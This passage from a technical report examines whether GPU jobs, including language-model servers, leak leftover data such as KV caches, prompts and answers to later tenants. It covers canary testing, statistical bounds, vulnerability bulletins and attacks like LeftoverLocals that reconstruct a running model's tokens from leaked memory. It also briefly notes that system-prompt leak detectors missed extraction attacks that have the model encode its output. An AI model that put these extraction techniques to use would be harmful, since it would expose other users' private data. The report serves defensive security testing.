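On a node the tester controls, both jobs can record the serial number or unique identifier that the driver reports for the GPU. The node's name doesn't identify the GPU, since many nodes have eight. With MIG, job B must also use the same memory slices as job A. With vGPU, a virtual machine may expose only an identifier for its virtual device, so the tester then needs the host's records to identify the physical GPU.

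A customer of a hosted model usually sees none of this. The provider may run many copies of the server behind a router that assigns each request to one. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), a study of what shared prefix caches reveal, notes that when the router ignores cache contents, a single probe reads only the server copy it lands on. Some providers also run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, so each job has two placements to confirm. In practice, only the provider can confirm them reliably.

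### Reading memory or reading answers

The result is clearest when job B can run GPU code, because one exact match in raw memory is enough to show leftover data. But the tester has to know which forms of the data to look for. A canary in a prompt is also stored as token numbers and as keys and values in the KV cache, and a search for the text alone would miss both. To get reference values for the KV cache, the tester can run the same prompt through the same model on another machine. The tester then looks for close matches, since small rounding differences may prevent exact ones.

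An ordinary user of a model server can search only the model's answers for leftover data. If the server mistakenly gives the user's request a KV page containing job A's data, the model may include the canary in its answer. It may instead paraphrase the data or produce nonsense, and a search for the exact string would then find nothing.

Developers sometimes use canaries for a related problem, planting them in a system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions to a model) to detect whether the model reveals it. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested the default canary checks in two detection tools, Vigil and Rebuff, and neither detected any of the leaks in its attacks. Both tools put the canary inside a comment, which a model is likely to ignore and never repeat. Comparing answers with the whole hidden text got around this, but an attacker can also ask the model to encode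 or transform its output. Accidental leaks involve no such request, so they may be easier to catch, but a tester should still search for the surrounding text as well as the canary.

Job B's prompt also affects the result. *ContextLeak* (2025), an audit of methods meant to protect private examples inside prompts, uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite the test question so that it detects the canary more accurately. In a test for leftover data, a prompt asking the model to repeat all the text before the question will probably reveal more than one asking for the capital of France.

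### Non-interference

Leftover data could also change job B's answers without the canary ever appearing in them. To test for that, the tester compares many runs of B after one version of A with many runs after another. The property at stake is *non-interference*: the distribution of B's output is the same whichever job ran before it. For two versions of job A, A₁ and A₂, and every possible output o,

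P(B outputs o | A₁ ran before) = P(B outputs o | A₂ ran before).

The definition concerns distributions because models often choose tokens at random, so two runs can differ even when nothing has leaked.

Testers need to decide in advance what counts as output. Sun and Xiao include everything other tenants can observe: the text, the arrival time of each token, usage and billing records, and any rejection. This definition suits judging a whole service. A test for leftover memory might compare only the text, because timing is also affected by prefix-cache hits and competition for the hardware, which are different leaks.

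This test also needs a control. If one run has a long job A and the other has none, B may behave differently just because the server was busier or had less free memory. Sun and Xiao therefore compare two cases that differ only in content. The victim sends a secret text in the first case, and in the second replaces every occurrence of it with an equally long text that nobody else uses. A difference in the observer's results then comes from the content of the victim's text rather than its length.

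They measure the difference by total variation distance,

TV = ½ × Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|,

where P and Q are the two distributions and the sum runs over all outputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It also equals the *advantage* of the best possible guesser: the probability of answering "the secret was there" when it was, minus the probability of giving that answer when it wasn't. If someone gives that answer in 60% of the runs with the secret and 50% of those without it, the advantage is 0.1. When both cases are equally likely, that guesser is right 55% of the time.

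Sun and Xiao prove that, for prefix caches, a limit on how well an observer can detect a particular text also limits how well they can guess an unknown one. Suppose the possible secrets have equal length and differ in one segment that fills whole cache blocks. If an observer's advantage at detecting any one segment is at most ε, then seeing the server's behaviour raises the chance of guessing the secret by at most about 2ε. With 1,000 equally likely secrets and ε = 0.01, the chance goes from 0.1% to at most about 2.1%. The proof assumes that the server uses content only to look it up in the cache. A bug that puts another customer's KV page into a request breaks that assumption, so the limit wouldn't hold.

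Statistical tests need far more runs than a canary search. A tester needs nearly 400 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000 of each.

### Other explanations for a hit

A model may reproduce text it memorised in training, including real names and addresses, or invent a convincing invoice or medical note. A user who receives a stranger's details in an answer can't easily tell either of these from a leak. A fresh random canary avoids this problem because the model can't have seen it in training and has practically no chance of inventing it. An old canary is less reliable if the provider trains on customers' prompts or someone has published the test data.

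With prefix caching, if B's prompt starts with the same text as A's, a correctly working shared cache gives B a faster answer but no text that it didn't already have. A test can go wrong if B's prompt contains the canary, because the model may repeat it. To exclude cache reuse, a tester can give A and B different opening text or use the vLLM setting that adds a separate secret value, a *salt*, to each job's cache keys. Waiting a few minutes may not be enough. Sun and Xiao cite providers that keep cached text for about five minutes to 24 hours.

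Rounding is the least obvious confounder. Computers store fractions and large numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, and adding another 1 gives 2048 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2050.

A server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the batch size can change the order in which a kernel adds numbers. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) traces one case in the code of an attention kernel, where the batch size helps determine how many parts the kernel splits a sum into. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but according to *LLM-42* (2026), they spread through the model's layers and from token to token, and can eventually change the answer even when the settings for choosing tokens stay fixed.

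Another customer's request can change job B's answer without any of that customer's data reaching B. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab with observing that many kernels give the same result every time for the same batch but different results when the batch changes. Getting identical answers to a repeated request on a quiet server therefore doesn't show that the answers will stay the same under load.

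On a dedicated node, the tester can avoid most of this by sending B's request alone. Kernels designed to give the same result in any batch also help, but *Vosti* (2026) notes that they can't compensate when the server gives them different inputs. The server may divide a long prompt differently from one run to the next, or reuse part of a cached prefix and recompute the rest. In a live service, the best option is to do the two kinds of run in random order, so that other customers' traffic affects both about equally. Equal lengths may not fully balance the comparison for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends tokens to different parts of the network based on their content.

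Strictly speaking, an answer that depends on the other requests in its batch violates non-interference even if no data was left over. So a statistical difference in B's text is a reason to look for leftover data but doesn't prove there is any. A recovered canary is much stronger evidence.

### When no canary turns up

Suppose that each valid pair leaks with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of no hits in n pairs is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, the tester finds the p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

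(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero hits in 300 valid pairs therefore limits the leak rate to about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a tester would get 300 blanks in a row less than 5% of the time.

Ibrahim and colleagues use Wilson intervals, a slightly more cautious method that allows for error in both directions. One of their attacks succeeded in all 200 trials, which gives an interval of 98.1% to 100%. By symmetry, no successes in 200 trials would give an interval of 0% to 1.9%, compared with an upper limit of 1.5% under the 3/n rule.

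Only valid pairs count toward the limit. If job B lands on job A's GPU one time in eight, 300 attempts produce about 37 valid pairs, and the limit rises to 3/37, or about 8%. A tester who divides by 300 instead will report a limit eight times too low. Bringing the limit back to 1% would take about 2,400 attempts. A tester who doesn't know how often the two jobs share a GPU can't report a limit, because the jobs may never have shared one.

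Even a valid 1% limit is weak for a busy service, because at ten million requests a day it would allow up to 100,000 leaks. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take three million valid pairs without a hit.

Many leaks aren't random in the way the formula assumes. A bug may occur every time under one condition and never otherwise, so repeating the same easy case 300 times reveals little more than the first few runs. In 2026, a configuration mismatch at the hosting company Cloudflare triggered a bug in the SGLang model server that exposed KV pages across requests, as Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) acknowledges. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), an account on a German IT site, the leak affected only prompts longer than 681,280 tokens, which the server was supposed to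 reject. No number of paired tests with short prompts would have found it. Cloudflare's tests before launch checked status codes and speed but not the content of the answers.

Aborted requests also need tests. KIberblick describes a related class of SGLang faults in which data from a cancelled request, still moving between GPUs, arrives in memory that now belongs to another request. A test in which every job A finishes normally would never trigger these faults.

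A useful test plan therefore varies prompt lengths, especially around the size of a KV page and the capacity of the whole cache, and includes cancelled, rejected and crashed jobs. Each condition needs its own limit. If a tester spreads 300 valid pairs evenly over ten conditions and finds no leftover data, the limit for each condition is about 10%. The 1% limit from all 300 pairs applies only to the average over that mixture, which may be very different from the service's real traffic.

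### Canaries in live services

An operator could also plant canaries continuously in a running service, which would cover real traffic and conditions that nobody thought to test. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes periodically inserting unique artificial strings into one tenant's context and scanning the answers sent to other tenants. It also suggests putting markers in individual sessions to detect when two users' cache entries share the same key, and logging any cache hit where the requesting tenant doesn't own the entry.

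The idea comes from a position paper that reports no trial of it. No operator appears to have published results from such monitoring, so its detection rate in practice is unknown. The failures of Vigil and Rebuff suggest that a monitor that reports no leaks offers little reassurance until the operator has shown that it can detect one on a deliberately leaky test server.

How often the operator plants canaries would matter a great deal. KIberblick puts the number of affected answers in the Cloudflare case at 155. Suppose that each had drawn on one earlier request, chosen at random, and had repeated any canary word for word. With a canary in one request in 1,000, the chance of catching at least one of the 155 leaks would have been

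1 − 0.999^155 ≈ 14%.

With one in 100, it would have been about 79%. An answer that drew on several earlier requests would improve the odds, and a model that garbled the canary would reduce them. The operator could also improve the odds by concentrating canaries in very long prompts and cancelled requests, but that requires some idea of where the next bug will be.

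## Can a later job read old data from a GPU's main memory?

Between 2013 and 2016, three groups of researchers tested whether one job could read data that an earlier job had left in a GPU's global memory, and all three recovered old data. The NVIDIA and AMD cards they used are long out of date, and the drivers have changed a lot since. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on an A100, an H100 or a newer data-centre GPU. The evidence for current hardware comes from driver code, security bulletins and assurances from the companies involved.

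### The first tests

In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) tested two NVIDIA GPUs under Linux: a Tesla C2050 with 5 GB of memory, made for computing clusters, and a GeForce GT 640, a consumer card with 2 GB. A first program allocated four 64 KB arrays, filled two with counting numbers, had the GPU copy those into the other two, and ended. A second program allocated matching arrays, left them unfilled, ran the same copying kernel and got back exactly the first program's numbers. The second program needed no special privileges and used only ordinary CUDA calls.

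Di Pietro and colleagues call this a complete leak. The arrays did leak completely, though they took up only 256 KB. The test showed that nothing cleared this memory between two processes, but not how much of a large job's data would survive.

In their case study, the researchers tested SSLShader, a publicly available program that used the GPU to encrypt web traffic. They made its encryption code repeatedly process the same 4 KB text, the opening of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, with a fixed key. Meanwhile, an attacking program allocated all the GPU memory it could get, searched it for the text or parts of the key, and overwrote it with zeros before the next attempt. They ran 50 rounds of 100 searches on each GPU and rebooted the machine after every round. On average, 30% of the searches succeeded on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla.

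It's hard to apply these rates to other programs. Because the attacker wiped the memory after each search, it could succeed again only if the encryption program had released new data since then. The search also stopped as soon as it found the first word of the text without the rest. Both choices would have lowered the rate. But the attacker already knew which text and key to look for. A real attacker might have to identify a key by its randomness, which Di Pietro and colleagues consider feasible because good keys look more random than most other data in memory.

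The original text was recoverable only because the program stored the encrypted version separately instead of overwriting the original. In general, a later job can read the final state of the earlier job's memory. This is a problem for language models because that state normally includes the KV cache.

On the GeForce, Di Pietro and colleagues also read memory that another program was still using. Their kernel declared more registers than the GPU had, and some of the overflow into global memory went to addresses that belonged to the other program. The number of exposed locations grew from about 32,000 after 1,000 attempts to 320,000 after 10,000. They also tried to change the other program's data, but failed. They considered the leak their most dangerous finding, but they couldn't reproduce it on the Tesla, and they suspected a driver bug.

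To remove ordinary leftovers, researchers proposed that CUDA zero memory before giving it to a program. They measured the overhead for buffers from 16 MB to 512 MB, and it rose in proportion to buffer size. GPU makers sold their products on speed, so they had a reason not to zero memory.

### Clearing by accident

In 2014, Maurice and colleagues tested which events would clear a GPU's main memory. On a Quadro card without error-correcting memory, their marker strings survived a change of user, a soft reboot and a GPU reset, and only a hard reboot removed them. The results were the same with NVIDIA's driver and with Nouveau, an open-source alternative.

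On a newer Tesla card, whether old data survived depended on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits so that the hardware can detect and repair errors. When memory powers up, the data and check bits are random and don't match, so something has to write to all of it before programs can use it safely. Old data disappeared when the driver loaded with ECC on, apparently because the driver wrote to all of the memory each time.

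The table combines the results from ordinary and virtual machines. The researchers compared a loaded and a reloaded driver only on an ordinary machine.

| Event between the two jobs | ECC on | ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| Change of user, driver stays loaded | Old data recovered | Old data recovered |
| Change of user, driver reloads | Nothing recovered | Old data recovered |
| Soft reboot | Nothing recovered | Old data recovered |
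| GPU reset | Nothing recovered | Old data recovered |
| Virtual machine replaced by another | Nothing recovered | Old data recovered |
| Hard reboot | Nothing recovered | Nothing recovered |

Maurice and colleagues concluded that the memory was cleared to make ECC work, not for security, because a security measure would also have cleared it with ECC off.

Users could therefore lose this protection without knowing they had it. They had a reason to switch ECC off, because it took up 12.5% of the card's memory. Persistence mode kept the driver loaded between programs, which saved start-up time but also skipped the clearing. Data centres that use persistence mode now depend on the deliberate scrubbing in NVIDIA's newer drivers.

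The test with two virtual machines is probably the most relevant to renting GPUs. On lab machines running the Xen and KVM hypervisors, the researchers gave one virtual machine the whole GPU, left their markers in the GPU's memory and destroyed the virtual machine. They then gave the same GPU to a new virtual machine and, with ECC off, could read the markers from it.

They could also read GPU memory without asking the driver to allocate any. On an ordinary machine, an administrator could read all of the card's physical memory, 1 MB at a time, through a small window in its control interface. This bypassed the GPU's memory protection and revealed areas that CUDA wouldn't allocate. It didn't work from inside a virtual machine, either on the lab's Xen system or in Amazon's cloud, because the hypervisor emulated the settings the method relied on.

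If a tenant on a bare-metal server could still read memory this way, zeroing it at allocation would not be enough, because the tenant never requests an allocation. To guard against this kind of attacker, Maurice and colleagues recommend clearing memory when it is released.

### Images from closed programs

Earlier research had used statistics about leftover data to identify which of a known set of web pages someone had visited, but hadn't recovered the pages themselves. People could still argue that the leftover bytes were of little use to anyone who didn't know how the GPU arranged them. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016) tried to recover the actual pictures.

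The tests used three consumer cards: an AMD Radeon HD 6350 with 512 MB of memory, an AMD R7 250X with 1 GB and an NVIDIA GTX 750 with 1 GB. The attacking program first filled the GPU's memory with one repeated byte value, so any other value must have been written later. It then monitored the amount of free memory. A sudden increase meant that another program had just released some, and the attacker copied the released memory. The attacker split the copy into 4 KB blocks, discarded those that contained only the filler value or only zeros, and joined adjacent remaining blocks.

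The attacker now has a long sequence of pixels but doesn't know the picture's width. Neighbouring rows of a picture usually look alike, so the pixel values almost repeat once per row. If the picture is 1,024 pixels wide, pixel 5,000 will probably resemble pixel 6,024, directly below it. A Fourier transform breaks a series of numbers into repeating patterns. For a picture, it produces regularly spaced peaks. A second transform counts these peaks, which gives the width. The program then looks for the sharpest difference between neighbouring columns, because that is normally where the right edge of the picture meets the left edge.

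In the first trial, a simple test program loaded 29 photographs into GPU memory and exited without clearing them. The attacker recovered all 29, at every size from 1,024 × 768 pixels down to 64 × 48. The attacker also recovered 23 of the 29 after the researchers added so much noise that people could barely recognise the pictures. At full size, the attacker found another 18 images that the test program had never loaded. Zhou and colleagues suspected these came from other programs running at the same time.

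They then tried four widely used programs. Google Chrome left pieces of its address bar, tabs and web pages. They also recovered the account name and email titles from a Gmail session. Adobe Reader left fragments of text from a PDF, and the image editor GIMP and the mathematics program Matlab also left recoverable data. The attack took a few seconds at most, much of it spent analysing the copied data.

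None of these programs was running a language model, and the method for finding the width works only on pictures. But Zhou and colleagues found the bytes within each block in their original order. Although GPUs may compress or rearrange data internally to save time, the hardware reverses this when a program reads the memory. An undocumented memory layout would therefore probably not have protected a language model's token numbers or KV entries either.

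### Why size and order mattered

In the array test by Di Pietro and colleagues, the second program recovered only part of the data unless its request matched the first program's. NVIDIA's driver was closed-source at the time, so they couldn't check why, but the way allocators work probably explains it. An allocator tracks free areas of memory and looks for one that fits each request. Just after a job ends, the areas it freed exactly fit a second job that requests the same sizes in the same order. A smaller request may cover only part of an old array, and a larger one may not fit there and be placed elsewhere.

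An attacker can get around most of this by requesting nearly all the free memory, as the attacking program in the encryption test did. That still misses memory held by the driver or other programs, and free pieces too small for a large request.

Recovery also depends on what has happened since the victim finished. Zhou and colleagues recovered all 29 photographs when their program was already running and could copy the memory immediately. When they first had to shut down the victim's virtual machine and start the attacker's, they recovered 25 completely and two partially, and lost two. They attributed the losses to the longer delay, during which other activity could overwrite the memory. Starting the attacker's machine may itself have overwritten some of the data, since its driver also needs GPU memory.

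Even so, most of the pictures survived the change of machine. A large GPU could retain even more old data, because a job overwrites only the memory it uses. If nothing clears an 80 GB GPU and the next job uses 20 GB, at least 60 GB stays unchanged. Data could therefore survive several small jobs, though a job that filled the GPU's memory would leave very little.

### Were cloud customers exposed?

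All three studies warn about cloud computing, but none recovered another customer's data from a commercial cloud. Di Pietro and colleagues ran no cloud test. Maurice and colleagues rented a GPU instance from Amazon. With ECC off, they found the same leaks within that one virtual machine as in the lab. Amazon's default settings had ECC on and persistence mode off, which should have cleared the memory whenever the driver loaded.

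The researchers thought of a way around this. An attacker could publish a machine image that switches ECC off, wait for a victim to use it, and then try to rent the same physical machine. They didn't attempt this because they would have had to rent many machines with no guarantee of getting the right one. When they contacted Amazon, its security team replied that it already addressed such concerns before allocating an instance to a new customer.

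Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, state that their attack works on cloud platforms. Their evidence is the experiment with two virtual machines, which they ran on their own computer with the QEMU hypervisor and the R7 250X. No cloud provider was there to clean the GPU between customers, so the experiment couldn't show whether such cleaning would stop the attack.

In the lab experiments, hypervisors passed on GPU memory without clearing it, on both AMD and NVIDIA cards. Amazon said it had added a step that dealt with the problem. Its statement doesn't contradict the lab results, but the general claim about clouds goes further than the evidence. Maurice and colleagues conclude that Amazon appears to clean GPU memory properly, but warn that nobody can be sure without knowing how it does so.

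Amazon's reply is a promise made more than ten years ago, and no published test supports it. Only the provider could easily run such a test. Customers should check that a provider's current statement on wiping covers GPU memory as well as disks and host memory, and crashes as well as normal shutdowns.

### Patches and newer flaws

Drivers have improved since those experiments. Wang and Oswald write that many of the flaws reported in this literature "have been patched in recent years". NVIDIA's published driver code and the forum explanation of slow allocations both suggest that the company scrubs memory deliberately. Trail of Bits suggests that the earlier studies of NVIDIA GPUs had made the company aware of this kind of problem.

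Two forum threads offer weaker evidence. In *What are the initialised values of numba.cuda.device_array()?*, a thread about the Python tool Numba, a programmer found that new GPU arrays were full of zeros, although the documentation didn't guarantee this. Another user recalled that the driver scrubs memory to prevent leaks between users and processes. The zeros fit that explanation, but the memory might also have held zeros already. In the older NVIDIA thread *Memory cleared after cudaFree*, a user wrote that the contents of newly allocated memory are undefined and warned that the behaviour could change at any time. Programmers who need zeros should therefore write them themselves.

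AMD had a leak of this type much more recently. Its 2025 bulletin rates the failure to clear global memory as medium severity, 6.5 out of 10, but gives it the highest rating for its effect on confidentiality. An attacker needs only an ordinary account on the machine, and the victim doesn't have to do anything. The affected products include the Radeon RX 5000, 6000 and 7000 series and many laptop processors, for which AMD released a corrected Linux driver package in May 2025. The bulletin lists no corrected version for three data-centre cards, the Radeon PRO V520, V620 and V710, and directs their owners to AMD's support engineers.

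Some of the researchers who reported that flaw were from the LeftoverLocals team, which had been studying a different kind of GPU memory. Zhou and colleagues had recovered images from AMD cards about eight years earlier, although with an older, closed driver. Publishing that leak evidently didn't keep the same type of fault out of later software.

In January 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in Unified Memory, a feature that lets a program use the same addresses for host and GPU memory while the driver moves data between them. According to NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025), an attacker could leak uninitialised memory through the Linux driver. The bulletin classes the flaw, CVE-2024-53869, as incomplete clean-up. It doesn't specify whether the exposed memory was on the GPU or the host, and either is plausible with Unified Memory. It also doesn't state that the data came from an earlier customer's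 job.

The flaw's record in the vulnerability database GCVE lists the R535 and R550 branches of NVIDIA's driver and vGPU software as affected. Providers use the vGPU software to share GPUs between virtual machines. GCVE also carries an automated estimate, dated October 2026, of about a 0.2% chance that someone would exploit the flaw in the following month. The Linux distribution Debian's status page, *CVE-2024-53869*, lists the driver packages for two newer releases as fixed, but the 470-series package for an older release as still vulnerable.

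This is the closest thing to public evidence of a gap in NVIDIA's memory clearing on recent drivers, but it is far weaker evidence than a recovered prompt would be. A tester would still need to know which memory leaked, how much, and whether it had belonged to another process.

The description of a flaw from May 2026 is even less specific. *CVE-2026-24198 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a race condition (a fault that depends on the exact timing of two operations) in NVIDIA's Linux driver. An advanced attacker could use it to leak "sensitive memory". That memory could hold leftover data, but it could equally hold data from a running program or the driver itself, so the flaw shouldn't count as a confirmed case of one job reading an earlier job's memory.

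### Current data-centre GPUs

At least one large computing centre, the MIT Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center, doesn't rely on the driver to clear GPU memory. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPUs don't clear their memory before a new user receives them, so the centre runs the vendor's clearing steps in a script after each job. It also gives each node to only one user at a time, so leftover data can pass between users only when a node changes hands.

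Their statement seems to conflict with the evidence that NVIDIA's driver scrubs memory. They may mean that the hardware doesn't clear its own memory, which would be compatible with the driver clearing it. They may also be describing older GPUs, or be unwilling to depend on behaviour that NVIDIA hardly documents. The extra script makes sense whether or not the driver scrubs memory. The paper describes how the centre protects its machines, so it can't settle what an unmodified A100 or H100 does after a job ends.

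Anyone with a data-centre GPU and control of the host could run a retest without much difficulty. The 2013 procedure would work for testing a process exit, and the 2014 procedure for testing virtual machines. The tests should also include events that those studies didn't cover, such as destroying a MIG partition or crashing the driver partway through a scrub. Researchers may have tried some of this, found nothing and seen little point in publishing. If so, a public negative result with the driver version and settings would be more useful than another general assurance.

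On the evidence published so far, the next process will most likely find zeros in main memory after a normal process exit on an up-to-date NVIDIA data-centre GPU. This is less certain after a change of virtual machine, a driver crash or a bare-metal rental.

### Tests of 25 GPU clouds

Between April and July 2026, the research company SemiAnalysis tested the security of 32 GPU clusters from 25 cloud providers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports the results. "Neoclouds" are companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The failures it describes involve networks, access control, monitoring dashboards, outdated software and weak isolation between containers or virtual machines, but none involves leftover GPU memory.

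Some of the failures were still serious. One provider gave its customers a monitoring dashboard whose access key let them read logs and measurements from every tenant, including banks and a national intelligence agency. Another left a default setting active on its InfiniBand network, the fast links between GPU nodes, so the testers could see 532 host names and endpoints, some belonging to other customers.

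The worst case was a provider whose tenants shared the control software of one Kubernetes cluster. The testers found three possible routes to another tenant's credentials and turned one into a working attack, which ran code in a second account they also owned. Another tenant was a company selling access to open models, and Nanos and colleagues warn that anyone using its service was exposing personal information to the other tenants. An attacker there could have targeted live traffic without needing to search old memory.

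The testers mostly checked the 25 providers' software versions for known flaws and looked for configuration mistakes. They don't report searching GPU memory for an earlier tenant's data, so they had little chance of finding any, and their results don't show that the providers clear their GPUs properly.

Some of their other findings make leftover data more of a concern. On the shared Kubernetes cluster, machines passed between tenants without a fresh installation. The cluster's software was more than two years out of date, including the tool that manages NVIDIA's GPU software on such clusters. If the driver was equally old, it lacked the January 2025 fix for uninitialised memory. The NVIDIA driver in the Microsoft Azure environments they tested was also older than their recommended minimum.

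The testers also note that leftover state could survive on a node's network card even after a perfect scrub of the GPU. Many nodes have a BlueField card, which contains a small computer with its own processor, memory and operating system. On at least one host, a tenant with administrator rights could access that computer through an open link. Reinstalling the host doesn't reinstall the card, so one tenant's changes could remain for the next. Nanos and colleagues advise providers to also reinstall the card's software and firmware between users.

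## Can a later job read old data from on-chip memory and registers?

Local memory and registers hold far less than global memory, and their contents change much faster because almost every kernel overwrites what the previous one left. A tenant who gets a GPU after the previous tenant has gone can recover data from the last few kernels at most, and starting a new driver or program may destroy even that. A program that alternates with the victim's program on the same GPU can recover much more, because it can collect leftovers from one kernel after another. Researchers have done this on GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm, Intel and NVIDIA, and in two cases they recovered text from a running language model.

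### How LeftoverLocals works

According to Trail of Bits, GPUs on most platforms finish one kernel before starting the next, even if the kernels belong to different users, because interrupting a kernel takes extra time. Each kernel receives its local memory at launch. On a GPU with the LeftoverLocals flaw, that memory still contains whatever an earlier kernel put there.

Tyler Sorensen of Trail of Bits found the flaw and demonstrated it with two programs that ran repeatedly. A "writer" filled all of the GPU's local memory with the number 123. A "listener" requested the maximum amount of local memory and, without writing to it, copied its contents to global memory, where the host could search them. A local memory full of 123s has no likely explanation other than a leak, even though the number isn't random.

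The listener's GPU code can be under ten lines, and the victim has almost no way to notice it because GPUs don't log reads of uninitialised memory.

In Trail of Bits' interpretation, the leaking devices violated the standard for Vulkan, a programming interface that most GPU makers support. The standard requires a GPU's software to uphold the operating system's guarantees about whether one process can see another's memory. That requirement would apply whatever the listener's code did. A GPU maker therefore could not excuse the leak by arguing that the listener is just a faulty program, even though programming standards treat the listener's reads as undefined behaviour.

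### Reconstructing a model's answer

The researchers then replaced the writer with a chatbot. They ran WizardLM-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. The GPU was an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large consumer card.

An attacker first has to find out which model the victim is using. Kernels that multiply large matrices work through them in small tiles and keep the current tiles in local memory. The attacker could therefore collect about 2.5 MB of weights and 2.5 MB of inputs from each of the model's 33 layers. This is only a sample, since a layer's weights and inputs can take up hundreds of megabytes. But the weights collected from all the layers add up to about 80 MB, which should be enough to recognise a published model and download the rest. Trail of Bits assumed that recognising the model would be straightforward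 and did not report testing this.

The attacker then waits for the output layer, which turns the model's final internal vector, *h*, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × h.

The weight matrix W takes up about 128 MB, far too much to steal from local memory, but the attacker already has it from the published model. The vector *h* takes up only about 4 KB, and a well-optimised kernel keeps all of it in local memory because every row of W is multiplied by it. The listener could recognise *h* as 4 KB of fractional numbers with zeros on either side, a pattern that came from the output layer nearly every time. The attacker then only has to multiply W by *h* to find the token that the victim's model was about to produce.

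Each run of the listener leaked about 5.5 MB, nearly all of the card's local memory. Trail of Bits puts the leak at about 181 MB per query, which is 5.5 MB times 33 layers. That figure seems to cover a single pass through the model, which produces one token, so a long answer could expose far more.

Trail of Bits describes the recovered text as highly accurate and shows an example, but gives no error rate. Some tokens appeared twice because the listener ran twice before the model calculated the next one. Others were missing because the listener ran too late. Sometimes it read other data as *h* and printed a junk token. It could also recover a slightly damaged vector and print a word with a related meaning, as in the example, where it printed "Facebook" when the model had named a different company. A model that picks tokens at random according to their scores would cause more errors, because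 *h* reveals the scores but not the random choice.

The demonstration is less realistic because the researchers replaced llama.cpp's kernel for multiplying a matrix by a vector. They did this because the original kept partial sums in local memory instead of the whole vector. Their replacement followed common GPU programming practice. They write that a more complicated calculation would have worked against the original, but they didn't demonstrate it. The experiment therefore shows that a normal way of writing such a kernel exposes a model's answers, but not that an unmodified copy of llama.cpp did so at the time.

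### Which GPUs leaked

The table combines Trail of Bits' tests with a Google report on Imagination's GPUs, which are mostly found in phones and other small devices.

| GPU maker | Leak found | No leak found |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro (A14), third-generation iPad Air (A12), MacBook Air (M2) | iPhone 15 |
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, Radeon RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G (integrated GPU) | None |
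| Qualcomm | Phones with Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 and Snapdragon 835 chips | None |
| Imagination | Other devices, reported by Google | PowerVR GE8320 in a Motorola phone |
| Arm | None | Mali-G71, Mali-G78, Mali-G710 |
| NVIDIA | None | GeForce RTX 4070 |
| Intel | None | Integrated GPU in a NUC mini-PC |

On the Arm devices, the listener found nonzero values but never the writer's canary. Arm's engineers examined the results and concluded that the values hadn't come from another process. Without a canary, the researchers might easily have counted those values as a leak.

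The Imagination results show why finding no leak on one device is weak evidence about the maker's other products. The only NVIDIA test used one consumer card, although the company also confirmed that its devices were unaffected.

### Why a wipe can come too late

Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs after a compute kernel. Trail of Bits found a flaw in how it did this. The driver ran the wipe as a separate kernel, so the GPU's queue could end up in this order:

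1. The victim's kernel finishes and leaves data in local memory.
2. The attacker's listener runs and copies the data.
3. The wipe runs and fills local memory with zeros.

The wipe works correctly in this sequence, and checking the memory afterwards would show only zeros. To close the gap, the GPU has to prevent any other program's kernel from running between the calculation and the wipe.

Application developers can clear local memory themselves by having each kernel overwrite it just before the kernel ends. On a GPU that doesn't interrupt kernels, the next program then finds none of the old data there. This is hard to do because a compiler may delete the final writes if nothing in the program reads them, and the kernels in an AI program are often deep inside libraries that its developers didn't write. AMD responded with the isolation mode, which uses a cleaner shader.

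Web browsers were already protected because WebGPU, the interface that gives web pages access to the GPU, fills local memory with zeros before a page's code can read it. Trail of Bits ran a listener in WebGPU and saw only zeros, even on devices that leaked through other interfaces. This protection slows programs down considerably, so designers of other interfaces have a reason to avoid it.

### Old values in registers

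Registers can leak in much the same way. A GPU keeps its registers in a large store and assigns part of it to each kernel. Normally, a kernel writes to a register before reading it. In *Whispering Pixels*, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) wrote kernels that read registers without writing to them first, and got back values from other programs. This happened on all four devices they tested, which were an M1 MacBook Air, an iPhone X, a Samsung Galaxy A52 with a Qualcomm GPU, and a desktop computer with an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2070.

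This attack takes more skill than LeftoverLocals. The compilers on these platforms never produced code that read an old register value, even when the source program used a variable without setting it. The researchers therefore had to edit the compiled GPU programs by hand. They also couldn't choose which compute unit their kernel ran on, so they launched enough copies to occupy all of them.

Apple and Qualcomm GPUs exposed every kind of value left in a register, including intermediate results. On the NVIDIA card, the attacker could see only values that a kernel had written to memory, and only from 16 of every 32 threads. The data may therefore have come from hardware that handles memory writes rather than from the ordinary registers, although the paper treats it as the same flaw.

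Even this narrower leak was enough to reveal a language model's text. Pustelnik and colleagues examined two AI frameworks, PyTorch and tinygrad, and both ran each layer as a separate kernel. Each layer therefore had to write its results to memory for the next layer to read, and those results were the values that leaked on NVIDIA.

They attacked GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, running in tinygrad. GPT-2 first looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds another vector for the token's position. It has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, so this step can produce only

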